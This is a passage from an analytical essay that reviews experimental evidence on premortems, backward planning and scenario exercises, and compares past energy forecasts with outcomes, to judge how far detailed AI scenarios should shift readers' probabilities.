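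The difference matters to anyone who uses the figure to defend backcasting. If a planner lists ten reasons for a failure and prospective hindsight raises that to 13, the extra three may be insights or padding. Extra reasons are useful in a brainstorm, because the team can throw out the bad ones later, but they could do harm in a forecast. Someone who judges how likely an outcome is by how many reasons come to mind will think it more likely with 13 reasons than with ten.

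### Imagining that the project has failed

Klein turned prospective hindsight into a procedure called the premortem. After a team has heard the plan for a project, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can find for the failure, especially ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

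In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for people who plan military air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention. It isn't clear that prospective hindsight led them to speak up, because people also had permission to criticise the plan during the premortem.

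According to Collins, there is little academic research on premortems, but two of the tests he describes are informative. In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and had them evaluate it in one of five ways. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

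The drop in confidence in this test does not show that the students' new estimates were more accurate, because confidence in a plan can be too low as well as too high. Veinott and her colleagues had no real outcome to compare the estimates with. A premortem probably lowers confidence through the same process that made Carter's victory seem more likely, except that people imagine failure instead. That is useful to a team that began overconfident, as many project teams do.

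Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring whether the ideas were good. In 2016 they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either ordinary brainstorming or a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams produced more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and better changes to the plan. The plan came from a real case, and premortem teams also found more of the serious risks that the original project had missed. There were at most about 25 teams, so the result needs repeating, but it supports the method much better than the 30% figure does.

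Teams do not always fix the problems they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in total, through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching plots, but few teams scaled back their designs.

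Premortems may also bias which causes people think of. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that people doing a premortem became less overconfident but tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. An AI company that ran a premortem on its safety plan might likewise list foreign competitors and hasty regulators before its own mistakes.

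For a short time, it seemed that language models might also benefit from prospective hindsight. In 2024 the economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham found that ChatGPT forecast some events from after its training data ended, including several Oscar winners, more accurately when they asked for a story set in the future than when they asked for a prediction. One possible reason is that developers had trained the model to avoid making predictions, and a request for fiction bypassed that training. If so, the story brought out a forecast the model could already make and did not improve it. Those models are long out of date, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

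### Planning a task from the end

In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) report what they describe as the first empirical tests of the method. They trace it to Lovins and Robinson, but tested it on tasks much smaller than planning a national energy system.

Wiese and colleagues tested whether planning backward would reduce the planning fallacy. People tend to predict when they will finish something by imagining the steps in order, and the imagined sequence usually goes smoothly. The researchers thought that working in reverse might disrupt this sequence and make people notice delays. In four experiments, people planned a task backward from its end, forward from the present or in no specified direction, and then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

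| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No set direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get ready for an imaginary date at 8 p.m. | 232 | 31 minutes early | 43 minutes early | 45 minutes early |
| Write an imaginary 12-page paper in two weeks | 136 | 2.3 days early | 3.4 days early | 3.8 days early |
| Finish a real project of their own within a month | 147 | 2.8 days early | 3.9 days early | 4.0 days early |
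| Finish a real project of their own within two weeks | 187 | 2.6 days early | 4.1 days early | 3.3 days early |

Backward planners predicted a later finish every time. Their estimates of the hours of actual work did not change reliably, which suggests that the extra time was more for interruptions and other commitments than for the work itself.

Only the last experiment compared the predictions with what happened. Two weeks later, 125 of the participants reported that they had finished their projects:

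| Direction of planning | Predicted days early | Actual days early | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| No set direction | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

Backward planning may have reduced the bias mainly by getting people to finish sooner, although Wiese and colleagues conclude that it eliminated the bias by changing people's predictions. The backward planners' average error was impressively small, at less than a fifth of a day, and was 1.03 days smaller than that of people who planned in no set direction. Their predictions account for only 0.18 days of that difference, and their earlier finishing accounts for the other 0.85. Among these 125 people, neither the predictions nor the finishing times of backward planners differed significantly from those of everyone else, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The comparison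 also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up but had not finished, and whose predictions may have been the worst.

The reason for the later predictions is also unclear. Backward planners reported more new insights in three of the experiments, but they expected significantly more obstacles in only two and listed significantly more steps in only one. The experiment about the date was the only one in which statistical tests linked any of these factors to the later predictions.

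If the result carries over to AI scenarios, backcasting could help with one problem MIRI's essayist complained about, that stories written forward from the present run too smoothly and so reach their endings too early. An author who worked back from superintelligence might notice more of the delays, such as the years it takes to build a power station, and give it a later date. Nobody seems to have tested this by having the same team write in both directions, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

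But Wiese and colleagues asked people when they would finish, not whether they would. The participants had chosen projects that they had to complete by a deadline, and in the third experiment the researchers excluded 17 students who predicted they would miss it. Someone backcasting from an AI outcome can't assume that the outcome will happen.

Park, Lu and Hedgcock found in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (2017) that people who planned backward were more motivated than those who planned forward and had higher expectations of reaching their goal. Together with the results on timing, this suggests that someone who works back from an ending might expect it to happen later but still be more confident that it will happen.

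For a student with an essay to write, the extra confidence may be partly justified, because motivated people work harder. The Dutch government could have made a similar argument about its transport targets, since its effort would affect whether it met them. A reader of *AI 2027* has almost no influence over whether an AI company builds superintelligence in a given year, so this argument doesn't justify any confidence the reader gains from rehearsing the steps.

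### Explaining a second outcome

Explaining a second outcome is a fairly simple way to undo the effect of explaining the first. Researchers had usually asked people to explain the opposite outcome. To test whether it had to be the opposite, Hirt and Markman had other students in the firefighter experiment explain two of the three relationships, in every combination and order.

All six groups returned to the control group's level, with average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33. If the students had simply averaged the effects of their two explanations, those who explained why risk-takers do worse and why risk-taking makes no difference would have ended up near 0.06, but their actual average was about 0.30. Those who explained why risk-takers do better and why it makes no difference would have been near 0.47, but they averaged about 0.27. The students were also just as likely to mention the relationship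 they had not explained as the ones they had. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they thought, after which they consider further possibilities for themselves.

Hirt and Markman then tested the limits of the remedy with 548 students and two invented high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Some students explained two versions of the same result, a close Medway win and a convincing one. They still remembered more facts that favoured Medway, but their predictions favoured Medway less than those of students who had explained only a convincing win, averaging 0.10 compared with 0.40 on an index where higher numbers favour Medway. The control group averaged −0.17. Hirt and Markman take this as evidence that even a variation on the same outcome makes people think more widely. But students who had explained only a close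 Medway win averaged 0.12, so adding the close win may simply have pulled the others towards a milder prediction.

In their third experiment, the remedy depended on how plausible people found the second outcome. Scenario writers could easily fail to provide a plausible one. An alternative that an author includes only for balance, and privately thinks absurd, is therefore unlikely to help much.

Based on Hirt and Markman's results, working through both endings of *AI 2027* should make people less sure that AI will kill almost everyone, provided they find the slowdown ending believable. It is less likely to affect their confidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because it arrives at about the same time in both endings. To reduce that confidence, someone would have to write an equally serious scenario in which AI research proves much harder to automate.

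### Separating the search from the estimate

Assuming that an outcome has happened seems to help people find the steps and obstacles on the way to it. The best evidence is the torpedo experiment, where the teams' ideas were both better and more numerous, and backward planners' later predictions also support it. The assumption also makes the outcome seem more likely, and the firefighter experiment shows that this can happen even when the evidence favours no outcome. Both effects probably come from the same narrowing of attention, so it would be hard for one person to keep the benefit without overestimating the outcome's likelihood, even by trying to be careful.

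A team could instead write down the probability of the ending before working out the path to it, then give the finished list of steps to people who have not spent months imagining that the ending is true. If the steps reveal a real constraint, such as a shortage of power stations, these outsiders can revise the estimate. If the team has become more confident but can't name anything it learned, the earlier estimate is probably the better one.

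Most of the people in these experiments were students who spent minutes on a question they had little reason to care about. People who write AI scenarios know far more about their subject, which may weaken the effect. But they also spend far longer imagining one outcome, and their public reputation is often tied to it, which may strengthen the effect.

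## Experiments on whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Scenario consultants often tell clients that imagining several futures will make them less sure of the one they expect. If they are right, a set of scenarios could correct the overconfidence that a single story produces. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

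Tetlock had spent about 20 years collecting experts' forecasts. He called some experts "hedgehogs", because they fit events into one big theory, and others "foxes", because they draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes usually forecast better. He thought scenario exercises, which force people to consider alternatives, might make hedgehogs think more like foxes.

### When the probabilities add up to 158%

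Tetlock's experts worked through possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, where Quebec might secede. Bryan Caplan, reviewing Tetlock's book for Econlib (2006), reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had imagined increasingly specific futures, such as one in which Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States. Each future seemed plausible while they were thinking about it, and they found it hard to keep the others in mind.

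The effect was largest among foxes who specialised in the subject. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger futures, which in this case protected them from it. In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that more detail made it worse.

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*, offers an explanation. It holds that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If *s*(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it as described, the judged probability that A will happen rather than B is

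*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

"Canada breaks up" covers several possibilities without listing them. Someone who unpacks it into particular ways of breaking up usually finds more support for it, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. Unpacking an outcome therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers that probability. The probabilities still add up to 100% when there are only two outcomes, but with three or more, someone who judges each against a vague "anything else" can easily give probabilities that total more than 100%.

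Suppose an expert starts with support of 6 for Canada staying united, 3 for Quebec leaving alone and 1 for a wider break-up. The exercise doubles the support for whichever outcome the expert pictures. The other two are grouped as "anything else" and keep their original support. If the expert pictures Canada staying united, the probability of that outcome becomes 12 / (12 + 4), or 75%.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Before the exercise | After picturing each in turn | Rescaled to total 100% |
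|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays united | 60% | 75% | 54% |
| Quebec leaves alone | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Canada breaks up more widely | 10% | 18% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | 139% | 100% |

The last column shows that rescaling does not remove the distortion. The exercise doubled the support for every outcome, so it gave the expert no reason to favour one over another, but the least likely outcome is still at 13% rather than 10%. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock's experts learned that their answers were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise, much as in the last column.

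Probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. It's harder to say how much the exercise damaged accuracy. The experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence of lower accuracy as limited, and dramatic change was unlikely in both cases. The same exercise might have made an expert's forecasts about the Soviet Union more accurate in 1988.

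Support theory also has exceptions. Unpacking a category into unusual examples can make people judge it less likely, because they think of those examples and forget the ordinary ones. A scenario writer who illustrates "AI causes a disaster" with a very peculiar disaster might therefore make some readers think a disaster is less likely.

### Wider ranges and higher confidence

Schoemaker (1993) found a more encouraging result in *Multiple scenario development*. MBA students forecast quantities that mattered to a business question of their own, such as profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which is probably an improvement because people who forecast by judgement usually give ranges that are too narrow.

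Schoemaker thinks scenario planning works by using one bias against another. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed, extreme future seem too likely, which helps offset a manager's excessive confidence in the ordinary future. Schoemaker and Tetlock may therefore have observed much the same effect, which helps someone whose range for next year's profit margin is too narrow but harms someone whose probabilities already add up to 100%.

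In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 people read zero, one or two scenarios and then forecast how a quantity, such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate, would change over the next 50 years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, even though a main purpose of using two is to show that the future could go either way.

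The two results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty is the spread of values that a person thinks possible, and confidence is how sure the person feels that a particular forecast is right. A manager who reads two scenarios may decide that oil could cost anything from $40 to $150 a barrel and also feel better informed, and so more comfortable with a forecast of $80. Schoemaker measured ranges, while the rise that Kuhn and Sniezek found was in ratings of confidence. They also found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty. (Schoemaker had no control group, which is another possible reason for the difference.)

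Seeing a second scenario can even strengthen the effect of the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who had also seen an opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original one and were more confident in them, apparently because a bad future seems worse when compared with a good one.

This seems to conflict with the firefighter experiment, in which explaining a second outcome removed the bias. The form of the answer may explain much of the difference. Hirt and Markman asked for a single number, so the effects of opposing explanations could cancel out. Tetlock asked for a separate probability for each outcome, so all of them could rise. The students in the firefighter experiment also wrote their own explanations, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek's participants only read someone else's.

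### Executives and the freight network

Companies that use scenario planning tend to grow faster and earn higher profits, but strong companies may be more likely to take it up. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) tested its effect on people with real decisions to consider, in three workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding what to build for the next 30 years of freight. The participants included chief executives of haulage firms, transport managers at large companies and government planners.

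In the first two workshops, each expert began by saying whether the agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, such as a highway or a rail line, and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts read their scenario at home, watched a video about it at the workshop and discussed what the region would need in that world. They divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed up to three as wasteful, then answered the same questions again. The groups then presented their conclusions to one another, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

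At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, 71% of judgements changed after the experts had worked with a single scenario. These changes included small shifts in confidence as well as reversals. Their direction depended on the scenario:

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Changed judgements | Became more favourable | Became less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% | 37% |
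| Wasteful | 70 | 31% | 69% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% | 52% |

The experts were assigned scenarios at random, so being given one was no evidence that it would happen. Their advice about real investments still moved towards what would suit that scenario. Experts who had been completely certain at the start were more resistant, changing only 37% of their judgements. There was no control group, so we don't know how many answers would have changed if people had just answered twice. But random changes would not explain why the answers moved in line with the scenarios. A bigger concern is that the same experts supplied the ratings of "useful" and "wasteful", and they may have been staying consistent with the votes they had just cast.

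Seeing all the scenarios did not change confidence overall. At the port, average confidence was 81% both before and after, although 69% of individual judgements changed. At the first workshop, support for the investments fell from 80% of judgements to 73%.

The third workshop provides the best evidence for scenario planning. In it, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each part of the freight network, from committing to specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. The share of choices committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. If the future is uncertain, a planner has good reason to keep options open. Phadnis and colleagues could not show that the flexible choices were better, because nobody will know for decades which roads the country needed.

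### A forecast with a known answer

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, avoided that problem by inventing the data. They gave 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand for every product varied at random around 125 units, with no trend, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. Some students saw only the graphs, while others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned favourable economic conditions and good reviews, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a parts supplier.

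| What the students saw | Average error of forecasts, in units | Expected sales from their production plans, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Graphs and two mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Graphs and two strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

A commercial forecasting program had an average error of 10.7 units. The students had 750 units of production to divide among the products, and the highest possible expected sales were 696. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and recalculated the production plans, the groups no longer differed significantly. The scenarios had therefore harmed the plans mainly by making the forecasts worse.

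The scenarios exaggerated the common error of paying too much attention to the last point when extrapolating a graph. For the less variable products, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units for each unit by which the last week's demand exceeded the average, while students with scenarios raised theirs by about 1.5. After a good week, students apparently took the optimistic scenario as the explanation and discounted the pessimistic one, and after a bad week they did the reverse. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. In all three groups, nearly everyone greatly underestimated how much demand varied.

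On average, the students rated the scenarios' usefulness for making forecasts above 4 out of 5. Executives may sincerely praise a scenario workshop that taught them nothing, so their praise is weak evidence that it worked.

The experiment is a little biased against scenarios. In a real company, a forecaster would be careless to ignore a dispute with a supplier. Here the stories were unrelated to the demand figures, so using them could only make the students' forecasts worse. But the two stories pointed in opposite directions, so a student who gave them equal weight would have stayed close to the average.

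### Abandoning a strategy that has stopped working

In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game with several rounds in which a successful strategy stopped working and players had to change it to succeed. Managers in that position often keep using the old strategy. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy, much as the most certain freight experts' views were the hardest to change.

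Belief in an alternative rose in this game, as it had among Tetlock's experts, and this was useful because the alternative was right. A second game in which the old strategy recovered after a bad round would show whether scenario analysis helps people judge when to switch or just makes them more willing to switch.

### Why the results differ

| People and task | What they worked through | What the researchers measured | Was there a right answer? | Result |
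|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political experts on Canada | Many detailed futures | Probability of each outcome | The total had to be 100% | The total rose to 158% |
| MBA students on their own business questions | Several scenarios | Width of ranges | Not yet known | Wider ranges |
| Students on 50-year trends | One or two scenarios | Confidence | Not yet known | Higher confidence |
| Transport experts on investments | One scenario, then several | Advice, confidence and preferred flexibility | Not yet known | Advice moved towards the scenario; later, choices became more flexible |
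| Business students on demand | Two opposing scenarios | Size of forecast errors | Yes, 125 units | Larger errors |
| Players of a business game | Several futures for the industry | Whether they changed strategy | Yes, to change | More players changed |

Most of these results fit a simple explanation, which is that people take a future more seriously after working through it. Whether this improves their judgement depends on how seriously they took it before and how seriously they should have taken it. Managers who can't imagine their strategy failing will probably benefit from scenario exercises, while a forecaster looking at random noise would do better without the stories. Where researchers built in a right answer, their choice of answer largely determined the result. The demand experiment rewarded people for ignoring stories, and the business game rewarded them for changing their minds.

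Someone who reads a single vivid AI scenario is in roughly the position of the freight experts before lunch, who had only one future to consider. The effect is then harder to notice. In the invented Canadian example, an expert who pictured only the wider break-up would raise its probability from 10% to 18%, and the total would reach just 108%. A reader of *AI 2027* who has never written down probabilities for the alternatives, such as slower progress or a successful treaty, has no total to check.

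Readers, like scenario teams, would therefore benefit from writing down their probabilities first. A reader who then wants to double the probability of an AI takeover has to lower the probability of some other outcome, and can ask what in the scenario justifies lowering it.

Reading a second scenario with the opposite ending is a less reliable remedy. If readers behave like the students with the demand graphs, they will favour whichever scenario matches the latest news. After a month of impressive AI results, the fast scenario will seem confirmed and the slow one out of date, even to readers who considered both from the start.

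The freight workshops suggest that a single scenario can be useful even if the reader hasn't decided how likely it is. A company choosing between a ten-year and a one-year software contract can ask what each would cost if AI agents made the software obsolete in three years. To decide how much extra to pay for the shorter contract, the company still needs a rough probability, which it should get from a source other than the scenario.

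## How past scenarios and backcasts outside AI turned out

The record of earlier scenarios is one source for that rough probability. If detailed accounts of the future had usually come true, a reader could give a new one some credit before checking its steps. The best records are in energy, because planners wrote about the year 2000 from the 1960s onwards and governments measure energy use.

### The soft path and the year 2000

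Americans used about 75 quads of energy a year in the mid-1970s. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or 1.055 exajoules.) Most official projections for 2000 ranged from 130 to 170 quads, but Lovins sketched a soft path that needed only about 95. The country used 98.5 quads in 2000, according to federal figures used in an energy chart by LLNL, a US government laboratory.

The total was therefore less than 4% too low. Lovins, looking back after 40 years in Trellis' *A trip down the soft energy path*, puts the gap at 0.8% after adjusting for actual economic growth. The projected trend was less accurate. The soft path had demand declining gradually after 2000, but Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) note in *What Can History Teach Us?* that actual demand was still growing by 1.7% a year in the 1990s.

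The mix of sources was badly wrong. The energy scientist Vaclav Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, calculates that Lovins had renewables supplying 30% of American energy by 2000, or about 32 exajoules. Leaving out large hydroelectric dams, they supplied 3.2. The soft path also had no nuclear power, while real reactors were still producing about a fifth of the country's electricity. (Smil is no kinder to the other side. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast about 15 times as much nuclear capacity as the country had in 2000.)

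Lovins blames policy for the energy mix. The renewables in his path depended on "aggressive support", and by his count federal policy was largely hostile to them for 32 of the next 40 years. They took off around 2010, roughly 35 years late by his account. He also says the path was "explicitly not a forecast", and a footnote in the 1976 article already called the proportions "only indicative and illustrative".

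This is a fair defence of a plan, but it applies to the total as well as to the mix. As a forecast, the soft path was very accurate on the total and badly wrong on the mix. A reader who excuses the error because the soft path was a plan can't also count the accurate total as a successful prediction. The economy did keep growing on far less energy than the official projections assumed, which supports Lovins's claim that this was feasible.

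Policy may not fully explain why renewables were used less than projected. In *Winner, Loser, or Innocent Victim?*, McVeigh, Burtraw and colleagues (1999) reviewed 25 studies that had projected the cost and use of renewable electricity in the United States. Costs generally fell at least as fast as projected, but market share mostly fell short because deregulation and better technology had also made electricity from fossil fuels cheaper. A backcaster who listed much cheaper wind turbines as a required step would have been right about that step but could still have been wrong about market share.

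### Judging a plan by what people did with it

Researchers can look at whether anybody acted on a plan, if accuracy is the wrong test for it. Jaco Quist's *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007) followed up several participatory backcasts seven to ten years after they ended. In a participatory backcast, companies, officials and citizens' groups help to choose the future and the steps towards it. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) continued this work by looking for "niches", small protected areas of research or business where people were trying out part of the vision.

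One Dutch backcast described a future in which new protein foods replace 40% of meat by 2040. It involved 30 researchers from nine institutes, with money from the government and companies. A follow-up study can find out whether companies developed the foods, whether funders paid for more research and whether any steps proved impossible. Nobody could have scored the vision for accuracy after ten years, and, as with the Dutch transport targets, missing it in 2040 would not show that the planners had reasoned badly.

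Influence is also the fairer test because a plan is supposed to alter the outcome. But a bad plan can be influential too, and it is hard to show in a follow-up study that the backcast caused what came after it. For example, companies that join a project on meat substitutes were probably already interested in them.

A month after the oil embargo of 1973 began, President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to end American oil imports by 1980. Craig and colleagues reproduce the plan's graph, which had a fixed endpoint and little or no analysis behind it. Some energy experts could see that the plan's steps would not end imports, and they said almost immediately that it would fail. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

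Experts are not always reliable judges of which plans will work. Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which nearly 200 energy specialists graded 1970s studies from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's soft path an E for quality, and those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. Both groups agreed that it had been very influential. The quality grades mostly followed the specialists' politics, so a reader in 1980 could have learned little from them about how much energy the country would use.

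### Eighty British scenarios, two decades later

In *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 80 British energy scenarios written between 2002 and 2009 with what had happened by 2022. They work at the Tyndall Centre, a climate research group that wrote some of the scenarios.

| | Britain in 2002 | Britain in 2022 | What the scenarios had for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
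| Final energy demand, in million tonnes of oil equivalent | 147 | 116 | Only one came close to the real figure |
| Coal | About a third of electricity | Nearly gone; the last power station closed in 2024 | All had coal, with or without carbon capture |
| Carbon capture in power stations | None | None | Most had it working at scale |
| Renewable power | A small share | More than ten times as much | Most had less |
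| Electricity as a share of household energy | 22% | 24% | At least 55% in the Tyndall scenarios |
| Electricity as a share of transport energy | Not given | 2% | More, wherever the scenario gave figures |

The scenario that came close on demand was "Red", a Tyndall backcast. Gharde and colleagues count this in favour of backcasting, because Red did not tie demand to past trends. The evidence for that is rather thin, since Tyndall wrote several other backcasts in the same way and those missed. Most of these scenarios described 2050, so Gharde and colleagues drew a straight line from the starting year to 2050 and read off the value for 2022. A scenario with cuts planned for the 2030s would look wrong on this test even if it had been right about everything up to 2022.

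Red may also have been right partly by luck. Efficiency did reduce demand, as hoped, but so did weak economic growth, the COVID-19 pandemic and the movement of some manufacturing abroad.

The result for coal is harder to excuse. Scenario planners say that their sets should cover the important possibilities, yet more than 80 scenarios left out the one that happened. The backcasts did no better. Every Tyndall scenario still had coal in 2050 because the starting target, a 60% cut in emissions, was loose enough to allow it. Working from a fixed endpoint meant that the scenarios didn't have to follow past trends in demand, but they still depended on the assumptions that came with the endpoint.

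In February 2026 ten experts met to discuss why the scenarios had missed so much. The workshop report for *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp disagreement about carbon capture. A climate policy researcher argued that it had mainly served to delay regulation, and said that by 2024 the world was capturing and storing only 0.03% of its carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. An energy modeller countered that it had been perfectly reasonable to expect carbon capture to work with coal, since oil companies had used the technology for years and it was "basically just pipes and compressors". A specialist in carbon capture thought the label covered so many different systems that people were arguing about different things.

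The modeller has a point, because a forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. But if these had been unrelated mistakes, some scenarios should have been too hopeful about carbon capture and others too gloomy. Nearly all of them leaned the same way. Participants thought this was because government departments had commissioned many of the studies and framed the questions, and because the usual computer models looked for the cheapest way to supply energy and represented rapid change poorly. (The same modeller was "absolutely certain" that scenario writers are now repeating the mistake with machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.)

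Eighty scenarios from people with similar funders, models and assumptions are therefore much weaker evidence than 80 independent ones. A reader who saw coal in every one might reasonably have concluded that Britain couldn't do without it. The main thing the writers failed to foresee was regulation. One participant credited European pollution rules with much of coal's decline, and suspected that many people would have doubted beforehand that such a big change was possible.

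Most of the people who wrote the scenarios weren't making predictions, but policymakers used the scenarios to decide what was feasible, and on coal the scenarios misled them. Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2026) were therefore too generous when they said, in a talk about the project, that the scenarios "were not wrong about the future" but had constrained the debate.

### American forecasts and compensating errors

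Forecasters who did mean to predict American energy use were no more accurate. Craig and colleagues compared projections for 2000 with the real figure of about 103 exajoules:

| Forecast of American energy use in 2000 | Exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute, 1963 (middle projection) | 141 | 37% too high |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% too high |
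| Revised version of the official forecast, 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Lovins's soft path, 1976 | About 100 | About 3% too low |
| The economists Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

The official forecasters assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, in step with the economy. After the embargo, Americans found ways to use energy more efficiently, and energy use no longer grew as fast as the economy. Hudson and Jorgenson had a much more elaborate model, and their assumptions about oil and electricity prices were roughly right. Their forecast of energy use was still far too high because the model could not represent how technology would change.

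The 1963 study shows how grading a scenario partway through can mislead. Its forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right, but only because two errors happened to cancel out. Demand grew faster than forecast during the 1960s and much more slowly after the embargo. Someone who checked only the 1980 total would have trusted the study's method and been misled about 2000.

More detail didn't help much either. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, spent several years and millions of dollars on a model of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and a few of its starting assumptions. The rest of the model barely affected the projections but made them look better supported. A long AI scenario could have the same problem if its forecast date depends mainly on two or three numbers.

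Craig and colleagues do not conclude that long-range forecasts are useless. Some warnings turn out wrong because they lead people to avoid the problem, so they shouldn't be judged by accuracy alone. But any forecaster whose prediction failed can use this as an excuse. To make it believable, the forecaster would need to show that somebody read the warning and acted differently.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred inventions

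In 1967 Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Their list included pocket telephones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and reported that fewer than half of the items were good and timely forecasts.

The list can be tested better than most scenarios because it gave a date and at least a rough probability. If "very likely" meant 80%, about 80 of the 100 items should have happened. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, even allowing for vague wording that judges could read either way.

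About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. A likely reason is that the cost of computing was already falling steadily and kept falling for decades. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of computing power in AI scenarios. It is less encouraging for everything scenario writers derive from those forecasts, because Kahn and Wiener were forecasting that devices would exist, which is easier than forecasting what governments and companies would do with them.

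### Shell and the oil shock

Shell is the success that scenario planners cite most often. Its planners wrote optimistic scenarios in which the oil market stayed calm and pessimistic ones in which it was disrupted, for example by a few oil-producing countries using their growing power over it. Craig and colleagues say that the exercise made managers alert to surprises, so Shell could respond more readily to the 1973 oil embargo.

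Scenarios may well have helped Shell in 1973, but the evidence is weak. Much of it comes from Wack himself, who published his account in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, when he already knew how things had turned out. Nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Comparing it with rival oil companies would help only a little, because they differed from Shell in many other ways.

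Wack's team deserves little credit for including a pessimistic scenario, because a set of scenarios that ranges from mild to severe will include something like the real outcome in almost any year. The team deserves more credit for its analysis of the exporting countries, which led it to expect a squeeze on supply. Others could check the reasons for that forecast, and it would have been just as good without the story about the river.

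Another group of planners, at SRI International in California, took more trouble over surprises. They wrote seven futures for the book *Seven Tomorrows* and deliberately made one implausible. In it, a preacher from the American West persuades the country to live simply. The planners knew that something they could not foresee might upset all their sensible scenarios. The odd story is a reasonable reminder of this, but it doesn't show how much probability to set aside for surprises.

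### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate researchers have argued about this for more than two decades. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. The panel grouped them under four storylines about how the world's population, economy and politics might develop, and declined to say that any was more likely than another.

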